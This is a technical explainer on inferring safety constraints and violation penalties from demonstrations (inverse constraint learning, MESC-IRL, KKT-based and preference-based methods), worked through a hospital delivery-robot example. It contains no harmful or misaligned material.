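The wet floor has the higher penalty even though the porter crossed it three times as often, because crossing it saved twice as many steps. With the clear route closed, the wet route has a cost of 11.7 and the quiet route 12.8, so the robot should cross the wet floor. This calculation treats all 20 breaches as deliberate. If some of the wet crossings were accidental, the true wet penalty is higher, and the quiet route could be the better choice.

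### Why the penalties come out in steps

The penalties are in the same unit as the nominal reward because that reward stays fixed during the fit and the program adjusts only the penalties subtracted from it. A penalty of 5.7 exactly cancels the advantage of a route that is 5.7 steps shorter. Ordinary IRL learns the whole reward, so it has no fixed reward to set the unit.

The size of the penalty still depends on the rationality coefficient, though. With $\beta$ written out, the wet penalty in the last example is

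$$w_{\text{wet}} = 4 + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{80}{15}.$$

It is 7.3 steps at $\beta = 0.5$, 5.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 4.8 at $\beta = 2$. Scobee and Sastry leave $\beta$ out of their later formulas because they assume the scale of the reward already accounts for it. The MESC-IRL formulas have no $\beta$ either.

That assumption is easy to violate by accident. Suppose each step takes two seconds and an engineer rewrites the nominal reward in seconds but leaves $\beta$ at 1. The same 100 trips now give a wet penalty of 9.7 seconds, or 4.8 steps. The estimate is almost a full step lower because keeping $\beta$ at 1 after the change of units amounts to assuming a more careful porter. The engineer would have to halve $\beta$ to get the same answer in both units.

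### Turning a penalty into a probability

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm produces bans, so comparing it with MESC-IRL requires a way of deciding which penalties count as bans. Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the move is constrained:

$$\zeta = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{R^R - \sigma}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_C^2}{2}}.$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The standard deviations $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_C$ measure how much rewards vary in the nominal world and in the learned constrained world. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes environments with different reward scales comparable.

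A penalty of $\sigma$ gives a probability of 50%. If $\sigma$ is 3 steps, the wet penalty of 5.7 gives 71% and the quiet penalty of 4.8 gives 64%. The formula is less sensible for very small or very large penalties. Glazier and colleagues want small penalties to have small probabilities, but a penalty of zero still gets 27%. Penalties of 30 and 300 steps both get more than 99.9%, even though one is ten times as severe.

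We should also be careful about calling $\zeta$ a probability. It depends only on the size of the penalty and the spread of the rewards, so a penalty estimated from five trips gets the same value as an equal one estimated from five thousand. It works as a rescaled penalty and is useful for separating "constrained" from "unconstrained", but it doesn't measure how sure the robot should be.

### What the recovery experiments tested

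The first experiment in the 2022 paper uses Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and moves that always succeed. Glazier and colleagues drew 10 independent sets of 100 demonstrations and measured the rate of false positives (constraints inferred where none existed) and the KL divergence from the demonstrations. Treating every state with $\zeta \ge 0.6$ as banned worked best overall. Higher cutoffs gave fewer false positives but matched the demonstrated behaviour less well, because they left too many states out of the banned set. At 0.6, MESC-IRL did about as well as the older algorithm or better. In the 2021 paper, MESC-IRL's advantage appeared when there were few demonstrations.

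The second experiment uses penalties on randomly generated grids. Each grid has six blue cells, six green cells and six randomly chosen penalized cells, with the start and goal at least eight moves apart. A straight move subtracts 4 from the reward, a diagonal move subtracts $4\sqrt{2}$, and reaching the goal adds 10. In the harder version, 10% of actions fail and the agent makes a random move instead. Glazier and colleagues again used 10 sets of 100 demonstrations.

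Both the false-positive rate and the divergence fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew. The 2021 paper also counted missed constraints, which became rarer too. At the best setting, MESC-IRL produced almost no false positives, although the criterion is fairly lenient. An unpenalized cell counts as a false positive only if its estimated probability exceeds the true one by more than 0.2. The formula gives a cell with no penalty a probability of 0.27, so the method can assign such a cell a penalty of up to about 0.88 $\sigma$ without this counting as a false positive.

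These results are good evidence that MESC-IRL can locate penalties and reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that it can measure severity, because Glazier and colleagues set every true penalty to 50 and so did not test whether it can tell a penalty of 10 from one of 50. A method that separated penalized cells from free ones and then gave all the penalized cells the same large number would have done well on both measures.

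That would have been hard to answer with these demonstrations anyway. Suppose going around a penalized cell takes two extra moves, which lower the reward by 8. With a penalty of 50 and $\beta = 1$, the odds of crossing are $e^{-42}$, or less than one in a billion billion. With a penalty of 30, they are about one in 3.6 billion. A hundred demonstrations would contain no deliberate crossings in either case. A fair test of severity needs penalties of several sizes and some detours long enough that the demonstrator sometimes chooses to cross.

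Failed actions help a little here, because the distance a demonstrator keeps from a penalized cell can indicate how severe the penalty is, even when nobody breaks the rule on purpose. If a failed action moves the agent in one of the eight directions at random, an agent walking beside a penalized cell has a 1.25% chance per move of landing in it. At a penalty of 50, that risk lowers the expected reward by about 0.6 per move, so walking past is usually better than losing 4 on an extra move to stay away. At a penalty of 500, the risk lowers it by about 6 per move, and staying away is worth the extra move. The demonstrator's distance is informative only if the model handles chance correctly.

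### When moves go astray

The simple noisy-choice formula gives the wrong answer when outcomes are random. Suppose the porter has to use a corridor beside a puddle, and the robot slides into it on one trip in ten. The usual extension of the formula multiplies each trajectory's chance of occurring by the exponential of its value. With a wet penalty of 5, it predicts a slide on fewer than one trip in a thousand, because it treats sliding as something the porter can choose to avoid. The log contains far more slides than that, so the gradient lowers the penalty until it reaches zero. A zero penalty wrongly implies that the porter doesn't mind wet floors, since the porter couldn't control the slides.

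*Maximum causal entropy* fixes this by applying the randomness only to the demonstrator's choices and leaving the environment's probabilities alone. In the corridor, the model then predicts a slide on one trip in ten at any penalty, so the slides don't affect the estimate. Glazier and colleagues adapt this version for their method. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, explains the problem in terms of entropy, a measure of randomness. The ordinary entropy of a trajectory is the randomness of the actions plus the randomness of what happens next, so maximizing it favors actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes.

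Their algorithm looks for a policy that earns a high reward, stays as random as possible and matches the demonstrators' feature counts. It subtracts each feature's weight from the reward as a penalty. When the match must be exact, the algorithm updates the weights as MESC-IRL does, using the expected count minus the demonstrated count and resetting negative weights to zero. A neural network can supply the features, so the method works on simulated robots and highway traffic as well as grids.

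In a gridworld where the environment sometimes ignored the agent's action, the method earned slightly less reward and broke slightly more constraints as this randomness increased. Two methods based on ordinary entropy did much worse. The results also confirm that the assumed level of randomness matters. Baert and colleagues set it with a coefficient that works like $1/\beta$, and on a simulated swimming robot, raising that coefficient from 0.00001 to 0.0001 cut the share of time steps with a violation from 33% to 0.2%.

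All of these experiments used demonstrators who were meant to follow hard constraints, so they don't test graded penalties either. In the traffic simulation, though, some cars started out breaking a constraint, and even an agent trained on the true constraints couldn't avoid every violation. Baert and colleagues scored agents by reward and by how often they broke a constraint, but didn't measure whether an agent that had to break one did so in the least harmful way.

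### Work since 2022

The basic idea behind the residual reward has held up well. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a 2024 result that reduces constraint inference to ordinary IRL for a broad class of constraint functions. Earlier methods had to solve a full constrained planning problem in every round of learning. The simpler method did as well or better in simulated control tasks. In 2025, Yue and colleagues analysed "reward corrections", which are closely related to the residual reward. They found that building constraints into the reward makes the problem easier to solve but can make the result less reliable in new environments.

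There has been less progress on measuring severity. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) uses penalties to handle demonstrations that break constraints. Standard inverse optimal control methods assume that the demonstrator obeys every constraint and touches exactly the right boundaries, which is rarely true of noisy data. Replacing the constraints with exact penalties removes that requirement and leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. But the method is meant to learn the demonstrator's objective, and, as before, the size of an exact penalty would not measure how much the demonstrator minds a violation.

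Zhang and colleagues come closer to estimating a penalty, though that is not their aim. Their method, which handles constraints of a known form, solves for a multiplier at each moment of each demonstration. The multiplier is zero when the demonstrator is clear of the boundary. When the demonstrator is pressed against the boundary, the multiplier times the slope of the constraint function shows how strongly the task reward favors crossing it. For a porter who always complies, this again measures the temptation to cross, which gives only a lower bound on the penalty.

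*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm meant to balance caution against the appeal of high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps. SafeQIL gives each action in each state a single score that combines the expected task reward with an assessment of how safe the states are. This score is enough to choose an action, but it could be low because the route is slow or because it is unsafe. To find the penalty for a wet cell, we would have to separate the task reward from the safety assessment.

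## How are costs estimated when the demonstrator keeps within a limit?

The porter may take an occasional wet trip because the hospital allows a few, rather than in spite of a penalty. The rule then caps the average number of wet cells per trip, and the porter makes the fastest deliveries the cap permits. A learner who assumes this looks for a cost function under which the porter's trips stay within the limit and every faster way of delivering the medicine exceeds it.

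### Closing off the faster policies

Gaurav and colleagues alternate between two optimization problems. Write $J^\pi(f)$ for the average total of a function $f$ over a trip under policy $\pi$. The first problem finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to a growing collection $\Pi$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J^\pi(r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J^\pi(c) \le \epsilon.$$

The second problem changes the cost function. It makes the least costly policy in the collection as costly as possible, while the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ stays within the limit:

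$$c^* = \arg\max_c \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J^\pi(c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{\pi_E}(c) \le \epsilon.$$

Suppose the robot must choose one of the three routes and keep to it, and the limit is 0.5. Only the wet and quiet cells can have costs, which lie between 0 and 1. At first nothing has a cost, so the best policy is the wet route. The porter never goes that way, so the second problem can raise the wet cell's cost to 1. The best policy is then the quiet route, and the quiet cell's cost goes up to 1 as well. In the third round only the clear route is within the limit, so the robot takes it, as the porter does, and the procedure stops with the same cost on both cells.

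According to the convergence theorem, the last policy added to the collection generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns exactly the same average reward as the demonstrator's. The first two assumptions are fairly mild. The third is easier to violate. It fails, for example, in a hospital with two clear routes of 10 steps each, and the proof then no longer applies.

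The proof is by contradiction, and it is worth following because of the cost function it uses. Suppose the procedure has stopped at some other policy. Every policy in the collection was the best one within a limit that the demonstrator also satisfied, so each earned at least as much as the demonstrator, and the third assumption rules out ties. Now take the reward itself as the cost, rescaled so that the demonstrator's total is exactly $\epsilon$:

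$$\hat c(s,a) = \frac{\epsilon\, r(s,a)}{J^{\pi_E}(r)}.$$

Every policy in the collection exceeds the limit under this cost. Solving the second problem could therefore have produced a cost under which they all exceed the limit, which contradicts the last policy being within it.

In the hospital example, suppose the robot earns 20 points for a delivery, minus the number of steps it took, so that the wet, quiet and clear routes earn 14, 12 and 10. With a limit of 0.5, their costs under $\hat c$ are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Only the porter's route is within the limit, but these costs have nothing to do with water or patients. The wet route has the highest cost because it is the fastest. The algorithm may not return this function, but the theorem guarantees only that the behaviour will match.

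### The practical version and its results

The exact procedure is hard to run, because the collection grows and the second problem is a difficult max-min. Gaurav and colleagues replace the minimum over the collection with the cost of a weighted mixture of its policies:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c J^{\pi_{\text{mix}}}(c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{\pi_E}(c) \le \epsilon.$$

This loses the convergence guarantee, because the mixture's average cost can rise while one policy in it stays under the limit. They report that in practice a policy that stays under the limit is usually close to the demonstrator's, and that the algorithm still converged in their experiments. They give more weight to the policies and trajectories that look least like the demonstrations, which helped slightly. Using only the latest policy instead of a mixture worked worse, and on one grid the learning cycled without converging.

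The learned costs, which range from 0 to 1, were compared with the true costs using mean squared error. Of the two other methods used for comparison, one learns hard constraints and the other adapts GAIL, an imitation-learning algorithm.

| Test environment | Limit learner | Hard-constraint learner | GAIL-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Grid B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
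| Pole balancing, move right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Pole balancing, stay in the middle | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Simulated four-legged "ant" | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Simulated "half-cheetah" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The limit learner had the lowest error in every environment. On the half-cheetah, though, the hard-constraint learner reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour more closely, despite its much worse cost function.

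When 10% of moves on Grid A slipped at random, the error fell to 0.02. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this drop to the wider range of states visited. When 50% of moves slipped, the error was back to 0.08.

They also used about 100 recorded trajectories from German highways. Under the learned cost function, a car should stay roughly 60 to 80 meters behind the car in front at 20 meters per second, and 125 to 150 meters behind at about 40 meters per second. Both are gaps of three to four seconds, which seems sensible, but nobody knows the true constraint in this case.

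The most awkward result for anyone who wants to infer severity from the learned costs is that the number of cells marked as costly depends partly on the limit the engineer picks. In theory, the limit's value doesn't matter because the costs can scale with it, but the neural network's output cannot exceed 1. When the experimenters raised the limit on the two grids from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99, the learner had to mark more cells as costly to push the faster policies over the limit, and the error grew.

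### What a multiplier measures

If the learned cost doesn't measure severity, perhaps the multiplier does. It is at least in the right units, steps per wet cell.

Lock the quiet ward again, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the best average reward when the limit is $\epsilon$ wet cells per trip. For any limit between 0 and 1, the robot should cross on a fraction $\epsilon$ of its trips and go around on the rest:

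$$V(\epsilon) = -6\epsilon - 10(1-\epsilon) = -10 + 4\epsilon, \qquad \lambda = V'(\epsilon) = 4.$$

This is also the only penalty at which the two routes tie, so that mixing them is as good as anything else.

In a building where crossing the water saves 9 steps, the slope is 9, so the multiplier is 9, although the rule, the limit and the water are the same as before. Neither calculation includes harm. If the hospital allowed one wet cell on every trip, the multiplier would be zero in both buildings, even if the water was slowly ruining the robot's motors.

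The multiplier measures what the hospital gives up by not loosening the limit a little, which economists call a shadow price. It could also measure harm, if a manager had loosened the limit until one more crossing would do exactly as much harm as the steps it saved were worth. That is a reasonable way to set a limit, but we can't tell from the porter's trips whether anybody set it that way.

Confusing the two costs can change the robot's decision. The original building's multipliers, 4 for wet cells and 2 for quiet ones, are the lowest costs that fit the porter's log. With these costs, the wet and quiet routes tie at 10 steps after the burst pipe. But if the robot learned about wet floors in the second building, the wet route comes to 6 + 9 = 15 steps, so the robot takes the quiet route past the sleeping patients.

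### Solving for the multipliers directly

Another group of methods avoids searching for a new policy in every round. They start from the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which the best trajectory under a constraint must satisfy in well-behaved continuous problems. Leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, they are

$$\nabla R(\tau) = \sum_t \lambda_t \nabla c(x_t), \qquad c(x_t) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, c(x_t) = 0.$$

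The Lagrange multiplier is zero unless the trajectory touches the constraint boundary, where the constraint gradient scaled by the multiplier must balance the reward gradient.

Suppose the porter keeps the robot some distance $x$ from the beds, and each extra meter adds 4 steps. We know the reward, $-4x$, but not the required distance $d$ in the constraint $d - x \le 0$. In the log, $x$ is always 1 meter. The reward's slope is −4 and the constraint's slope is −1, so the multiplier is 4. Because the multiplier isn't zero, the robot must be exactly at the boundary, so $d = 1$ and one trip is enough to find the rule. If each meter added 9 steps, $d$ would still be 1 and the multiplier would be 9.

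Real demonstrations never satisfy the optimality conditions exactly, so the usual approach minimizes the *residual*, the amount by which they fail. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) does this for straight-line boundaries, linear dynamics and a quadratic objective. Finding the multipliers for a fixed boundary is a least-squares problem, and so is finding the boundary for fixed multipliers. The algorithm alternates between the two, then adds boundaries one at a time for as long as each reduces the residual enough. It always converges, but not necessarily to the true boundary. If the learner already knows how many boundaries there are and when the demonstrator touches each one, enough varied contact points determine each boundary exactly, up to scale, which leaves the scale of the multipliers arbitrary too.

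### Inventing better trajectories

The KKT conditions describe the demonstrations and nothing else, so they reveal little about places the demonstrator never went. Counterfactual KKT, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, adds invented trajectories to fill the gap. It works in four steps:

1. Learn a model of the robot's dynamics from the safe demonstrations.
2. Take a stretch of 24 time steps from a demonstration, make 64 variants of it by adding random noise to the controls, and play them out in the model.
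3. Score each variant by its reward over the stretch plus an estimate of the reward still to come, and keep those that beat the demonstrator's own actions.
4. Train the constraint function to give the kept variants high values, while it fits the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

The reasoning refines the 2018 idea of Chou and colleagues that any trajectory better than the demonstrator's must be forbidden. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-scoring variant must break the constraint at some step if the demonstrator is optimal and the model and reward estimate are exact. Because none of these conditions holds perfectly in practice, Zhang and colleagues also checked the kept variants against the true constraints. On five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of the variants contained a forbidden state.

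In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on trajectories that may break the constraint, averaged 0.43. On the five robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints violated the true constraint in 35% to 97% fewer time steps than policies trained with ICSDICE's constraints.

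The learner needed both kinds of evidence. With only the invented trajectories, it ranked states well by how likely they were to be forbidden, but it set the cutoff so low that it rejected every transition in the test data. With only the KKT conditions, it was too lenient on four of the five robots.

When the form of the constraint is known and only one number is missing, the KKT conditions and the learned dynamics are enough to estimate that number. From a single trajectory, this simpler version estimated the half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98, against a true value of −3. Its estimate for the ant was much less accurate, at −2.05 against a true value of −3.

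All of these tests concern where the boundary is. The training captures little about how severe a violation is, because it pushes the average constraint value of every kept variant above the same margin, whether the forbidden state is a puddle or a cliff. The capped multipliers add no separate information about severity, because the neural-network version computes each one from the constraint value.

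### Why a good separator can be a bad ranking

The same problem affects any learner that finds costs by telling the demonstrator's states from other states, and we can work out exactly what such a learner measures. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a constraint function toward −1 on states from the demonstrations and +1 on states from simulated trajectories, using squared error. Suppose a state appears $e$ times in the demonstrations and $s$ times in the simulation. If the function can fit each state separately, the error is smallest at

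$$\hat c = \frac{s-e}{s+e}.$$

Any state that the simulation visits and the demonstrator avoids gets a score of 1, however bad it is. Breaches make the scores differ, but not in a useful way. Take the 100 trips with 15 wet crossings and 5 quiet ones. If the simulation visits each cell 50 times, the wet cell scores 0.54 and the quiet cell 0.82, so the quiet cell looks worse. If the simulation visits the quiet cell only 10 times, its score drops to 0.33 and the wet cell looks worse. The porter has done nothing different. (The penalty fit to the same trips gave 5.7 steps for wet and 4.8 for quiet, because it took account of what each shortcut saved.)

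Yang and Sibai apply a cutoff to the scores and don't need a ranking. They use the resulting safe and unsafe labels to train a filter that corrects dangerous controls. In four simulated tasks, the filter worked about as well as one trained on the true labels.

### Pooling several tasks

A learner that sees only one task can easily end up with the trivial solution of banning everything the demonstrator didn't do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe this as the typical outcome. To avoid it, they pool demonstrations of different tasks that share the same constraint. If the porter also delivers instruments to the operating theatres, those trips show that the theatres aren't forbidden. Kim and colleagues found that the variety of tasks produced a tighter set of constraints in simulated control problems.

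Pooling tasks could also help estimate severity if the rule is a penalty. The porter gains different amounts by breaking the rule in tasks with different stakes, which can give both a lower and an upper bound on the violation cost. If the rule is a limit, different stakes only produce different multipliers.

That approach needs to know the reward for each task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, do without the rewards by using a simple fact about averages: if two policies keep within a limit on the average, so does any mixture of them. Suppose we have logs from three porters, all of whom keep within the hospital's limits:

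- Ana averages 0.2 wet cells per trip and no quiet ones;
- Ben averages no wet cells and 0.3 quiet ones;
- Carla averages none of either.

On a graph, the three porters' averages form the corners of a triangle, and any policy whose averages fall within it is safe. A policy with 0.1 wet and 0.15 quiet cells per trip is halfway between Ana and Ben, so the robot may use it. We didn't need to know what the porters were trying to achieve or whether they were good at it. With more features, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid, and an ordinary constrained planner can search inside it for the best policy for a new task.

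Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe using such data. For any policy outside it, some constraints fit all the demonstrations but make that policy unsafe. If the demonstrators are optimal for varied enough rewards, the set eventually grows until the robot loses no reward by staying inside it.

The edges of the set are not reliable exchange rates between costs. The line from Ana to Ben suggests that 0.2 wet cells are as bad as 0.3 quiet ones, which would make a wet cell one and a half times as bad as a quiet one. But the hospital may have two separate limits, 0.2 for wet cells and 0.3 for quiet ones, and allow a porter to use both in full. The edge slopes only because nobody in the log did so. Also, once the clear route closes, every trip crosses a wet or a quiet cell, so no policy is inside the triangle.

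### Would ordinary inverse reinforcement learning do as well?

The search for limits usually involves three nested problems: finding the cost function, the multiplier and the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that finding the multiplier separately is unnecessary, because it appears only in the product $\lambda c$. If every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, then $\lambda c$ is itself an allowed cost function, and the learner can learn it directly as a penalty. This is ordinary IRL with the nominal reward held fixed.

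Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. Their basic version broke constraints less often than a standard method with the multiplier. With a few changes to stabilize training, it also earned more reward before the first violation. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms and the results varied a lot from run to run. Hugessen and colleagues say they can't conclude that IRL is better in every case. Still, given these results, anyone who wants to keep the third level needs to show that it helps.

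Liu and colleagues accept that the simplification makes learning more stable, but they object that the penalty may not transfer. As in their example of the two paths, a penalty that is just large enough in one place can be too small in another. They add that turning the penalty back into a constraint requires the optimal multiplier, and finding it amounts to solving the constrained problem that the simplification was meant to avoid.

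Lindner and colleagues raise a stronger objection by proving that two tasks can share a limit while no single penalty explains the behaviour in both, even if the rewards are known. The hospital's limit of a quarter of a wet cell per trip is an example. Crossing saves 4 on ordinary deliveries and 9 on urgent ones, where each step matters more. In both tasks the best policy within the limit is to cross on one trip in four. A penalty makes that policy optimal only if it equals 4 for ordinary deliveries and 9 for urgent ones. Even in a single task, the penalty doesn't ensure that the robot keeps within the limit, because at exactly 4 crossing on every ordinary delivery is equally good.

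Hugessen and colleagues say the learned function can still transfer because it is equivalent, up to a scale factor, to the one that the three-level method learns. An engineer can therefore, they say, use it as a constraint in the new task and fit a new multiplier there. This works for a single rule. A penalty of 4 learned in the first building is too small in the second, but a multiplier of 9/4 corrects it.

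A multiplier doesn't work when one learned function covers two rules, because it scales both costs by the same factor. Suppose the function again gives the wet cell 4 and the quiet cell 2. When the clear route closes, no policy can keep within the limit, so there is no correct multiplier and an engineer has to choose one. The wet cell has the higher cost because the shortcut across it used to save more steps, so any multiplier above 1 sends the robot past the sleeping patients, just as the 10% margin did when it broke the earlier tie.

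## How can choices between two rule-breaking trajectories be turned into graded costs?

If a porter never breaks a rule, we can't tell from their trips which rule they would break first, but we can ask. We show the porter two recorded or simulated trips, one across a wet cell and one past the sleeping patients, and ask which is worse. The porter can answer without waking a patient. We also choose the length of the detour in each question, so we don't have to wait for a trip where going around happens to be about as bad as breaking a rule.

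### Prices from a few questions

The usual model for such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the noisy-choice model with two options on the menu. Write $V(\tau) = R(\tau) - \sum_i w_i n_i(\tau)$ for the value of a trip with its penalties included. The probability that somebody prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is then

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta V(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta V(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta V(\tau_2)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,\big[V(\tau_1) - V(\tau_2)\big].$$

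Suppose we put three questions to the hospital's staff:

| Which would you rather have? | Answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One wet cell, or 5 extra steps | even split | $w_{\text{wet}} = 5$ |
| One quiet cell, or 12 extra steps | even split | $w_{\text{quiet}} = 12$ |
| Two wet cells, or one quiet cell | 73% choose the wet cells | $\beta \approx 0.5$ |

An even split means the two options are equally good, whatever $\beta$ is, so the first two rows give the costs directly. In the third row, two wet cells cost 10 steps and a quiet cell costs 12. The log-odds of 73% are about 1, so a difference of 2 steps implies that $\beta$ is about 0.5.

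Both costs lie within the bounds we got from the porter's three trips (4 to 9 for a wet cell, at least 10 for a quiet one). After the burst pipe, the wet route costs 6 + 5 = 11 steps and the quiet route 8 + 12 = 20, so the robot should cross the wet floor. We can now rank the routes even when the water has spread over three cells, which we couldn't do from the porter's trips alone. The wet route then costs 21 steps, one more than the quiet route, so the robot should take the quiet route.

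I wouldn't trust the quiet route's one-step lead. If 100 people answer each question, an even split has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which at $\beta = 0.5$ is an error of 0.4 steps in each cost. Crossing three wet cells triples the error in the wet cost to 1.2 steps, which is more than that lead.

The model also treats disagreement between staff as noise. If the staff are perfectly consistent but hold different views, the even split at 5 steps gives the median person's cost, and the 73% reflects how much their views vary rather than how carefully they choose.

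### What comparisons between breaches leave open

Suppose we had asked only about pairs of trips that take equally long and each break one rule once. With the costs above, 97% of people would choose a wet cell over a quiet one. These choices determine only $\beta(w_{\text{quiet}} - w_{\text{wet}})$, which is about 3.5. Costs of 5 for wet and 12 for quiet fit, but so do 105 and 112, or 0 and 7, which would mean that nobody minds a wet floor.

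Adding the question about two wet cells removes part of this ambiguity. The two answers give $\beta w_{\text{wet}} = 2.5$ and $\beta w_{\text{quiet}} = 6$, so a quiet cell is 2.4 times as bad as a wet one. The costs could still be 5 and 12 with $\beta = 0.5$, or 0.5 and 1.2 with $\beta = 5$. At 0.5 steps per wet cell, the robot would cross the wet floor even when the clear route is open. The scale can also matter in an unavoidable conflict. If the wet route were 4 steps longer than the quiet one, the robot would take the wet route under the first pair of costs and the quiet route under the second.

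Comparing a wet cell with a compliant option, called the *anchor*, removes both ambiguities. An anchor such as "five extra steps and no breach" has a known value, so the comparison fixes both the zero point and the unit.

We can find the costs without the anchor if we assume that two wet cells are exactly twice as bad as one, as we did to get the ratio of 2.4. If people split evenly between one quiet cell and one wet cell plus 7 extra steps, the two costs differ by 7 steps. The ratio and the difference together again give 5 steps for a wet cell and 12 for a quiet cell, although every trip in every question broke a rule. With a compliant option, we can find the cost of a single wet cell without knowing how the harm adds up.

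### Sorting demonstrations into groups

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, build a full learning method on the Bradley–Terry model. They call it PBICRL, for preference-based Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning. The reward in a state with features $\phi(s)$ is

$$r(s) = (\mathbf{w}_n + \mathbf{c} \circ \mathbf{w}_p)^\top \phi(s).$$

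The nominal weights $\mathbf{w}_n$ are known. Each feature also has an unknown penalty weight in $\mathbf{w}_p$ and an unknown indicator in $\mathbf{c}$, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if it isn't. The circle multiplies the two entry by entry, so an indicator of 0 switches the penalty off completely. (Penalties here are negative numbers added to the reward.)

Comparing demonstrations two at a time is tedious, so in PBICRL a person sorts them into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Every pair of demonstrations from different groups then counts as one comparison. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, this yields 10,800 comparisons.

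The program searches for the weights by random sampling. At each iteration it picks a feature and either flips its indicator or changes its penalty slightly. If the change makes the rankings more probable, the program keeps it. If the change makes them less probable, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. At the end it returns the most probable values. Because it doesn't train a new policy during the search, it took under an hour on two simulated robots, compared with about six hours for the limit-based method of Gaurav and colleagues.

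### Why sorting needs margins

Papadimitriou and Brown object that the Bradley–Terry model does not capture how much better one option is than another. I think the data is more to blame than the model. In the hospital example, the 73% did reflect the size of the difference, since a larger difference would have produced a larger majority. But when a person sorts demonstrations into groups, every good one beats every bad one, so there are no percentages to learn from. The fit can then keep improving as the estimated gaps grow, as it did with the porter who never broke a rule.

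PBICRL supplies the missing information through *margins*. For a trajectory $\tau_i$ in group $k$ and a trajectory $\tau_j$ in a worse group $\ell$,

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,[\bar r(\tau_i) - \bar r(\tau_j)] - m_{k\ell}\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step. A larger margin $m_{k\ell}$ means that the better trajectory needs a bigger lead to reach the same probability, so the fit moves the two groups further apart.

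The margins come from asking the expert an extra question about ratios. A porter might say that the gap in severity between one wet cell and one quiet cell is 1.4 times the gap between no breach and one wet cell. If the penalty for a wet cell is 5 steps, the gap between wet and quiet is 7 steps, and the penalty for a quiet cell is 12. PBICRL tries several sets of margins, infers the penalties for each, and keeps the set whose penalties best match the stated ratio.

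In the main test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal in the top right corner. Entering an orange region carries a penalty of −10 and entering a red one −100. Unlike the tests by Glazier and colleagues, this one has penalties of different sizes. With all margins at zero, PBICRL correctly identified the two constraints and estimated their weights fairly accurately. An older method without the indicators also penalised two features that should have had no penalty.

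PBICRL needed the margins to capture how bad the red region was. The expert judged the gap between bad and very bad demonstrations to be about four times the gap between good and bad ones. The tuned margins were 0 between good and bad, 2.9 between bad and very bad, and 6.0 between good and very bad, and they improved the estimates considerably. A second test, on a simulated robot arm with penalties of −20 and −100, used a ratio of about one to one between the two gaps.

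These results show that PBICRL can turn a correct ratio into roughly correct penalties, but not that people can supply the ratio. The experimenters knew the true penalties, and the factor of four matches the groups' average rewards under those penalties. The ratio is also harder to judge than it looks, because it depends on how long the demonstrations in each group spent in each region, not only on the red penalty being ten times the orange one.

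Papadimitriou and Brown average the reward over each trajectory's length because demonstrations vary in length, but this causes a further problem for a robot like ours. If every step has a reward of −1, the average is −1 however long the trip is, so the comparison ignores delays. The clear route would score −1 and the wet route $-1 - w_{\text{wet}}/6$. If choices split evenly between them, we would infer that a wet cell has zero cost, when the true cost is 4 steps. We need the total reward to express the cost of a breach in steps.

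### Finding the boundary

Papadimitriou and Brown also compared PBICRL with the limit-based method of Gaurav and colleagues. Two simulated robots ran along a track with an unmarked boundary, at position 8 for the half-cheetah and 10 for the ant. Being past the boundary carried a penalty of −50 or −100.

| Squared error in the boundary's position | PBICRL | Limit-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.073 | 69.74 |
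| Ant | 0.20 | 103.37 |

The limit-based method missed by about 8 and 10 units because it placed the boundary near the robots' starting positions. However, PBICRL had a much easier task because its data showed where good and bad demonstrations differed. It received 100 of each, labeled as good or bad, while the limit-based method received 200 demonstrations that all counted as good, though some of them crossed the boundary.

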